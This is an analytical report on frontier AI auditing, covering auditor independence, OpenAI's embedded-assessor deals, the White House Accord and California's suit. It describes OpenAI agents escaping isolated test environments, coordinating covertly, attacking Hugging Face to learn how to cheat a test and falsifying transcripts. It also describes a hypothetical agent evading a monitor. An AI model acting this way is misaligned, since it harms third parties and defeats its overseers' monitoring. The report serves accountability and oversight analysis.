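The paper's guess was that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. At a May workshop, over 100 researchers and engineers discussed how to produce reliable evidence about AI systems, from training to deployment. The organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), described the network of independent evaluators and auditors as only beginning to emerge, which makes the paper's dates look optimistic.

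### What outside testing looked like before the proposal

Brundage and colleagues reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found no assessments that met their full definition of an audit. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Those given access before a launch rarely had more than a few weeks, and some had only days. Evaluators worked under terms set by confidential contracts and faced strict limits on how many requests they could send. Some companies also switched to a weaker model at busy times without saying so.

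Evaluators mostly tested models for biological, chemical, nuclear, cyber and deception risks. The authors knew of no outside evaluator that had assessed a frontier lab's safety culture or tested a Chinese system before its release. Some of the companies' claims about their safeguards were so vague that an auditor had little to verify.

The testing was still useful, because the UK and US government institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Access has since improved, with several labs promising in autumn 2026 to let outside assessors work inside them.

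### Lessons from Boeing, Enron and other cases

Many industries accepted serious outside scrutiny only after a disaster. The US began requiring approval of new drugs after the medicine sulfanilamide killed over 100 people in 1937. Brundage hopes that the AI industry can do so without one. The proposal also draws on food safety, product testing and cybersecurity, but its most useful cases come from aviation and finance.

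The US aviation regulator gradually delegated more of its certification work to manufacturers. Boeing certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX. Some Boeing employees acted as the regulator's representatives, and in an internal survey, 39% of them reported undue pressure from managers and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and Congress limited self-certification in 2020. For AI, the proposal concludes that a lab should not certify itself, and that overseers need enough expertise of their own to challenge the lab.

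Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, is a more awkward example for the proposal because it did have an outside auditor. It paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen had reason to keep the client happy and was checking work it had helped to design. The proposal calls for strict limits on consulting by AI auditors. It also acknowledges that financial audits have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud, and therefore states openly that AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits assume the company is not trying to deceive the auditor.

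Food inspectors can draw on a century of science about contamination, and accountants have detailed rules for what a correct figure is. By the proposal's own account, AI auditors have no comparable criteria yet. Comparisons with other industries therefore help most with how to keep auditors independent, and much less with how to decide whether a model is safe.

### Who pays the auditor

Outside evaluators depend on philanthropy and money from the labs. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, pointed to a possible conflict of interest because evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators called for standards for independent evaluators, and California has since enacted some independence rules.

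Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but that this is not enough, because the auditor may still want a new contract or access to the next model. They also want lead auditors to hold no direct shares in the company, people who move between labs and audit firms to observe cooling-off periods, and audit firms to avoid relying heavily on one client.

In finance, that last rule often means that no client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. The rule would be hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few labs. An audit firm with five equally large clients gets 20% of its fees from each. It would need at least seven such clients to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%. The proposal suggests setting a higher limit or having audit firms also take work from other kinds of company.

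Insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry levy could pay instead. Insurers look attractive because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. However, some exclude harm from AI, and the proposal describes insurance as better suited to the everyday risks of using AI than to the uncertain dangers of developing it. Insurers may therefore have least interest in paying for audits of catastrophic risks, the main subject of frontier audits. The proposal does not choose a payment model, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives work, but it calls for progress towards one by the end of 2026. At AAL-3 and above, it would not let the audited company pay at all.

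### Who can refuse

Without a legal duty, a lab can decline an audit. Customers and investors may press for one, but a company that does not sell to businesses faces less pressure. The proposal gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which puts little priority on releasing products. A careful lab may then bear the cost of an audit while its competitors avoid it. The proposal therefore favours legal requirements in the longer term, perhaps for companies above a set threshold.

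If a lab agrees to an audit but withholds records without good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw adverse inferences, with an arbitrator to settle disputes. This goes further than accountants usually do, since they normally respond to missing evidence with a qualified conclusion or a disclaimer. A regulator should therefore ask whether an unfavourable finding is based on evidence or on the lab's refusal to provide it.

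Auditors may also refuse. An audit firm is usually much poorer than a lab and could be ruined by a lawsuit over a critical report, so it might avoid the riskiest systems, where outsiders are most useful. The proposal includes legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but not so much that nobody is liable when an audit misses something.

### How many auditors there are

Brundage and colleagues estimate that probably only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute, the largest public body in the field, had over 100 technical staff.

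Labs can also hire the same people at much higher pay, as Kahn notes. In response, Brundage proposes "dream teams" that combine staff from accounting, cybersecurity and AI safety organisations with academics. He and his co-authors also propose training university researchers and creating a system of professional credentials. Auditors might rush the work if the law required thorough audits before there were enough people to do them, so they urge policymakers to monitor the supply of auditors before setting requirements.

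The shortage of experts also affects auditors' independence. Many experts used to work at the labs and still own shares in them. Under the proposal, these people could contribute to an audit if they disclosed their interests, but they could not lead it.

### Would the levels lead to box-ticking?

A lab could easily advertise a numbered level by saying it had "passed AAL-2" even if the auditor had found serious faults, because the level describes the auditor's work. If AAL-1 became the legal minimum, labs might settle for it, because it is far cheaper and leaves out most of the company.

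Brundage and colleagues accept that companies will optimise for whatever auditors measure. They propose keeping the goals of an audit fixed, letting the methods change, and leaving room for professional judgement. They prefer private auditors under public supervision to government auditors, since governments struggle to match private salaries. They also propose an organisation to audit the auditors, which could withdraw their credentials or fine them. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. But the board's inspections still find auditors who follow procedures and miss larger problems, so a similar body for AI may reduce box-ticking without ending it.

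The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that covers matters such as the evaluator's identity, conflicts of interest and limits on access or publication. AVERI is a founding member of the forum, and its staff helped write the standard. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard". He wants a much more detailed "gold standard" that covers questions such as when auditors should see information about a model's training.

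A more basic question is what auditors would measure companies against. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Dean Ball, who advises AVERI, writes that frontier models face no safety or security standards. He opposes imposing any now because he doubts that policymakers could design them. If he is right, auditors would rely mostly on the labs' own frameworks, which the labs can rewrite.

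Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). Brundage and colleagues largely agree, since they describe audits as a source of evidence and say that standards and incentives must come from elsewhere.

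Bogen also co-wrote a September paper that warned of capture by industry and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect large companies by being too costly for small ones. Brundage and colleagues concede that a start-up might not launch its product if it cannot manage even a basic audit. The September paper also argued that industry proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights. AVERI's list of risks is broader but does not mention discrimination.

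### AVERI's backers

AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, towards a goal of $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist AI insurer, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier labs. Brundage also disclosed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had offered the institute free use of their models.

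The insurer has an interest in the result because it writes standards for AI companies, and audits would help it check who follows them. Lab employees may own shares that bad publicity would hurt, although Brundage describes them as people who "would love to see more accountability". However, no donor provides a majority of AVERI's money, and it does not plan to sell audits, although it wants to run pilots with companies. These ties would matter more if AVERI became an informal watchdog over auditors, as Brundage hopes it will to some extent. The paper recommends that the boards of such bodies have substantial membership from outside the AI and auditing industries, and it would be reasonable to apply the same test to AVERI.

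### Use in enforcement and adoption so far

The levels would probably work best as a condition of sale. A hospital or defence ministry could require a minimum level in its contracts, and the paper recommends that governments do so for high-stakes uses. But the contract should also specify which findings are acceptable, since a report can be AAL-2 even if its findings are damning.

AAL-2 has an advantage for proving a breach because its auditors compare what a company did with what it promised. But a regulator may have difficulty getting the findings. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to fix problems before anything is published, and the public to get only a summary. They propose sending the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Without a legal right to the full report, a regulator might never learn of a breach that the company had already corrected.

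A clean AAL-1 result is as weak a defence as other limited assurance. A clean AAL-2 result would be better evidence of reasonable care in the areas the auditor sampled. The proposal warns against giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits by unqualified people.

The scale could become a standard that courts and regulators apply to others, but so far no law or company seems to have formally adopted it. In July 2026, Illinois went further than California or New York by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what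 counts as an adequate audit. Any such guidance could borrow from the AAL descriptions, and an Illinois auditor could cite them as best practice in the meantime.

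## Outside assessors inside the labs and the White House Accord

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge that day. OpenAI was under pressure because its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. An embedded assessor is an outsider who works inside a lab for a period, with access to internal systems and staff. In its report on Sol, METR had already given one reason to want embedded assessors, which is that hidden faults are hard to detect from outside.

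Employee-level access is a lot to promise, because an engineer at a lab can usually search the code, read colleagues' messages, look up old training runs and ask almost anyone a question. METR wrote in October that outsiders studying unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, including training code and the company's simulation tools, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

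### What outsiders could already see

OpenAI had used outside testers for years. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described their work as confirming the company's claims about critical capabilities and safeguards, or adding evidence for them.

In February and March 2026, METR got more access than most outside assessors. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how staff used those models. METR wanted to know whether the companies' own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against security and monitoring.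 METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

Embedding therefore gives assessors time on site and contact with staff more than access to secret models. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic came close to embedding because METR interviewed employees.

On 22 September, ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle was that the company should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Security researchers commonly allow this because a published flaw helps attackers until someone repairs it. This means a regulator may learn of a fault from the report only after it has been fixed, though the company may still have broken a rule while the fault existed.

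### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and a fourth organisation, Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models.

| Assessor | Question | Access | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research: six people, four months | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, some researchers | Two public reports |
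| METR | How did a model misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss? | Saved versions of the model, records of its training and tests, monitoring records | Report to follow |
| Transluce: six weeks from early December | How good are OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour after training? | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | One public report, and an unredacted version for a board committee |
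| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems during training? | Internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some published |

Apollo Research is looking for subversion, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on them. OpenAI has given Apollo four claims to assess: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

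These claims are specific enough to be proved false. One confirmed attempt at subversion in the internal records, for example, would disprove the claim that models have never tried it. Confirming that claim is much harder, because Apollo would have to know that the records are complete and that it would recognise an attempt.

METR's assessment covers one reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever behaviour earns a high score, which can teach the model to cheat. Within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to, METR can choose what to look for and design its own experiments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour that included internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was smaller. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitors but have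 not settled its scope.

Transluce, a nonprofit, will examine tests that OpenAI uses to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. OpenAI relies on its own tests when it argues that a model is safe. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and desks. The two plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027. OpenAI intends the follow-up to include information on how test results affect decisions to release models, which would bring the work closer to an audit.

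Goodfire's role is the hardest to describe as independent. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi thought this looked like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. If OpenAI controls Goodfire's work, that work is a first-party check.

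None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi also pointed out, so none of the engagements is a compliance review.

### How far the agreements fall short of the pledge

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Internal messages would also show what staff said before they knew an assessor would question them.

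OpenAI answered that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Both points are fair, since API access, for example, would not let METR examine model versions saved partway through a training run. But Altman promised employee-like access in September, when the lack of standards was already known.

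Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired have been harsher. They had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face report, and all three think the November terms are a retreat from Altman's promise and make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate, given the public commitment.

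Balesni was in a position to know, and Transluce's own description of its access supports him, though as a dismissed employee he may hold a grudge. thezvi noted that OpenAI had ostensibly fired the three for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Staff will probably remember the firings when they talk to the new assessors, whether or not the firings were justified.

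### What OpenAI can keep out of a report

OpenAI's control begins before the assessors arrive. It must approve each Transluce staff member, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, Mother Jones reported. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

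Separate rules cover Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff. Suppose an engineer wants to tell Apollo that a manager switched off a monitor for a weekend. If the engineer is not on OpenAI's list of approved staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, though it can ask OpenAI to approve more people. If the engineer is on the list, Apollo can listen, but it can publish what it heard only if OpenAI formally confirms it (a step called attestation) or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm and the logs are missing, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but the public would probably not learn that the monitor was switched off.

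OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a draft report, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, while OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. These terms are better than METR's in June, when it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its post on Sol.

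So OpenAI apparently cannot veto a conclusion just because it dislikes it, but it can remove the supporting evidence, which may leave readers with no way to check a serious claim. Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Labs often use their strongest models only internally for a time. If Transluce found the worst deception in such a model, the public report would have to omit it.

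The full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes over access and redactions to the same committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, quotes testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it had twice formally requested a delay of models and met no resistance. The group found this encouraging but said the testimony lacked details of when and why. The committee therefore seems able to act on a bad report, though outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had.

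According to a column in the Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that evaluators should publish key findings without the company's editorial control, and OpenAI has called for editorial independence. The columnist proposes that evaluators control their technical conclusions while companies correct errors and flag dangerous details. An independent reviewer with security expertise would then decide what to withhold, and the report would record the reasons for any redaction and any material disagreement. This seems a good solution because the company, which has the most to lose, would not decide what to withhold, but it would need a reviewer whom both sides trust with the lab's secrets.

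Even the existing terms could help an enforcer. Transluce plans to publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, and to document its working conditions under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. Apollo calls its similar rights "meta-transparency". A regulator with the power to demand documents could start from the list of refusals, since a private confidentiality agreement does not normally defeat a subpoena. But this would help only a regulator that has such a power and a reason to use it.

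### The White House Accord

OpenAI described its pilots as support for a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball also calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

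Under the Accord, each company promises to:

- set up internal controls to monitor what its AI can do
- form internal teams to run those controls
- work with independent outside auditors
- create an independent committee to oversee the teams.

The arrangement resembles the one American law requires for listed companies' accounts, in which managers maintain controls, an outside auditor examines them and a board committee oversees both. But listed companies face penalties if they ignore these duties, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects their auditors. The Accord includes neither penalties nor inspection of the assessors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding".

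In early October, Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the US securities regulator, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force would consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

Members of the task force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on the first deadlines. SpaceX attended on behalf of xAI, which it owns. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the White House statement. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. Among other things, the controls should keep models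 from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and each "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, still called the Accord "nonbinding". As of 4 December, none of the deadlines had passed.

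A company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have any standards, so the auditor may start with no criteria. If the auditor helped write the standards, it would be judging its own work, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron. Because the standards are internal, a company could also set them low enough to pass the audit.

The board committees may have few outside findings to review at their first meeting. Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January at the earliest, and Apollo's four months would end in mid-March even if its team had started on the day of the announcement. OpenAI's committee could still check whether the company had hired an auditor and written its standards, but it would have to judge the controls largely on the company's own account of them.

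### Who counts as an auditor

Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that checks companies' cybersecurity, says in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the Accord leaves a large gap by not defining who may assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A firm might help design a lab's controls, agree to a narrow assessment and then report favourably on those controls, and customers might take the report as an endorsement of the whole system.

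Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on the quality of the work. She also recommends accreditation where appropriate. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so a rule that favoured accredited firms would send it customers. Such a rule could also shut out research nonprofits such as METR and Apollo, which have done much of the serious testing so far. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

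Her argument holds up despite this interest. OpenAI can cite four agreements as support for the same commitment, even though they address very different questions and vary widely in independence. Apollo's question about whether OpenAI would detect subversion bears directly on OpenAI's controls, and so would METR's proposed test of the monitors. It is harder to see how Goodfire's work for OpenAI's own researchers could count as an outside audit.

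The State of AI, a commentary site, points out that no body accredits assessors of AI capabilities, but argues that this is no reason to wait. It cites the Trust Services Criteria, which accountants use to examine technology companies' security controls for SOC 2 reports. The first firm to do this work was not accredited. Buyers began by refusing to take sellers at their word, and the criteria, assessors and accreditation followed. This history suggests that customers could press for AI audits before regulators agree on who is qualified. But members of the public at risk from a dangerous model may not be customers, and so may not be able to take their business elsewhere as a cloud company's buyers can.

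Some firms are already combining the two kinds of work. Desai describes a joint offering from AICPA (the American accountants' institute) and AIUC (the specialist AI insurer that helps fund AVERI). It pairs a SOC 2 examination with a certificate based on quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

### Research and audit applied to one safeguard

A hypothetical lab runs a monitor over its internal AI agents and requires staff to review every alert within 24 hours. Over a year the monitor produces 3,000 alerts.

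An auditor would draw 60 alerts at random and compare the times in the log with the rule. If staff reviewed three late, the auditor would report a 5% failure rate in the sample, which suggests about 150 late reviews in the year. Another auditor with the same records and sample should get the same answer. This audit would not test whether the monitor detects the behaviour it is supposed to catch.

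A research team might build an agent that tries to copy files without setting off the lab's monitor, run it 20 times and find that it succeeds in four. The lab has not necessarily broken any rule, because its rule covers only the alerts that the monitor raises. Another team with better evasion methods might succeed ten times, so the result depends heavily on who does the testing.

The research finding is probably more important for safety, but the audit finding is easier to use in enforcement. If the lab had told customers that it reviews every alert within a day, three late reviews would show that the statement was wrong. The four successful evasions could matter in a negligence case, because a lab that received the team's report and left the monitor unchanged could not easily claim that it was unaware of the weakness.

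An assessor could do both in one engagement if the parties agreed at the outset to use the lab's rules as criteria. The November agreements are mostly for research, although Apollo's four claims could link the two kinds of work because evidence can contradict each one.

### Can a broken voluntary promise count as deception?

The Accord is voluntary, so the government cannot sue a company merely for breaking it. But American consumer law also covers statements that companies make voluntarily. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it could affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

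The FTC has used this power on voluntary schemes before. Under the Safe Harbor framework, American companies could choose to certify that they protected Europeans' personal data to an agreed standard. In January 2014, the FTC settled with twelve companies that still claimed to take part after letting their certification lapse. In 2011 it settled a broader case against Facebook, which included a charge that Facebook falsely claimed to certify the security of apps in its "Verified Apps" programme. Facebook's alleged claim is close to a lab claiming an outside assessment that never took place.

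Whether a commitment can be enforced depends much on its wording. If a signatory falsely announced on 1 January that it had hired an external auditor, the FTC or a state attorney general could check whether a contract existed by that date. A pledge that a company "will aim to have" a committee meet by 31 January promises very little, because the company can miss the date without breaking the pledge. Courts also tend to treat lofty commitments as aspirations. Hewlett-Packard investors sued after the company's chief executive broke its ethics code, and in 2017 a federal appeals court rejected their claim that the code had misled them.

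Altman's pledge falls somewhere in between. "Employee-like access" has a fairly clear ordinary meaning, and Transluce has said publicly that its access is not comparable. But OpenAI's lawyers could say that Altman was describing a plan, that he set no date, and that OpenAI announced the actual terms in November, before the assessors finished any work. A customer who signed up after that could hardly claim to have expected more. A regulator would also have to show that the promise mattered to buyers. Whether an assessor can read Slack may matter to a bank that lets AI agents into its systems, but not to someone choosing a chatbot for homework.

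Another question is whether a statement about safety policy is commercial speech when it is made outside an advertisement. The California Supreme Court took a broad view of commercial speech in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). It held that the state's false advertising rules could apply to factual claims Nike had made in press releases and letters defending its factories' labour practices. Nike settled the following year for $1.5 million, so no court decided whether its statements were false.

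State attorneys general may be more willing than the FTC to bring such a case, because the FTC is part of the federal government that chose self-regulation. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's deception claims will let a court consider how far a lab's public statements about safety bind it.

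## The Hugging Face investigation and California's suit against OpenAI

California's suit grew out of the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents at once in environments it meant to keep isolated, but some agents found ways to contact one another and reach the internet. Without being told to, hundreds of them then spent about two and a half days breaking into Hugging Face's systems, mostly to learn how to cheat on the test. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

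### Six days inside OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are METR staff. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. METR and Redwood both published the report on 26 August, but the two copies describe the same investigation, so they do not corroborate each other.

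OpenAI says it commissioned the report, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits. On 29 July, OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they did. OpenAI asked for one of the seven, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour, and set the period to study, 26 June to 13 July.

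The first visit lasted two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, once to clear up questions about the data and once to fill gaps in it. They started with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning text, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the last visit they had about 1,300, most of which came from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. They also had a copy of the board and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack.

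Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. Early accounts had described it as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but Wijk and colleagues thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked. OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks, so they could pass only by cheating. The agents that joined the attack often acknowledged in their reasoning text that it fell outside their task.

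To check whether the records were complete, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages and looked for the agents that wrote them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's traffic, although most transcripts had small gaps.

A more serious weakness is that people did not read most of the evidence. The transcripts were so long that the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also made up about 5% of the attackers. Sol made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often accepted the attacking agents' view of events. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them but could not rule it out. They also estimated that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, in what looked like small trials.

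The seven questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how it had arisen in training. They also did not cover the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. METR had described a fuller kind of investigation the day before the agreement. According to the news site The Decoder, such an investigation would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months.

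OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the outline and terms of the engagement. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning text, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they had marked the removal. They changed the report's emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI's feedback. They did not see OpenAI's own report on the attack before publication and did not check its claims.

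### The two claims

On 16 November, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The allegations have not been tested in court. Defendants in California have 30 days to respond after they receive the papers, so OpenAI's first formal answer is not due before mid-December.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on two legal grounds. One is the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. To prove fraud under the UCL, as under the FTC's deception test, the state does not have to show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. The state alleges that OpenAI promised to test experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed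 signs that agents had escaped.

An outside compliance review would help to test the allegation about internal policies, but Wijk and colleagues did not do one.

The other ground is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as polluting a town's water. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the state's argument that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

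The nuisance claim looks less certain. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, and they later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 an Orange County judge rejected nuisance claims against makers of opioid painkillers. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a break-in at one company did not harm the public at large. The state answers that OpenAI's agents caused many other incidents, and that any product that relies on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk next. The lead paint judgment depended on proof that the companies had known of the danger, so evidence of what OpenAI knew could matter a great deal.

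The state wants a court order to stop the practices, the return of money OpenAI gained through them, and civil penalties. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, the order would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

The penalties are up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. If a court found 80 incidents and counted each once, the two named defendants would pay at most $400,000 between them, a very small sum for OpenAI. But in a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person the sellers had misled. By that method, if a false assurance had reached a million Californians, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant, though a judge could set a far lower figure.

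A court order could also require an outside audit of OpenAI. Tom's Hardware reports in *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* that Florida's attorney general has asked a court for a temporary order halting OpenAI's frontier work unless outsiders supervise it. An earlier example of outside checks is the FTC's 2012 order against Facebook, which required an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. In 2017 the assessor, PwC, found Facebook's controls effective for a period in which the company had learned that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. A judge who orders an audit of OpenAI would therefore need to say what the auditor must look at.

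### Why SB 53 is not one of the claims

The suit's caption cites only section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which is the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against nuisances. It does not cite SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because the state can use a breach of another law to show that a practice is "unlawful" under the UCL.

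Bonta also has an agreement with OpenAI. He signed it in 2025 when he cleared the company's restructuring, according to a newsletter by Drecksler (2026) that relays Politico's reporting. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. If that account is right, the state could have relied on a more specific promise than the public assurances it cites under the UCL, although a breach of the agreement might be harder to prove without the committee's records.

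### What the state relies on

The complaint opens with a summary of the case. The state gives its source for the summary's claims about 80 incidents and about the subpoenas. The table lists the most likely public source for each of the other claims.

| Allegation | Paragraph | Source | What Wijk and colleagues could add |
|---|---|---|---|
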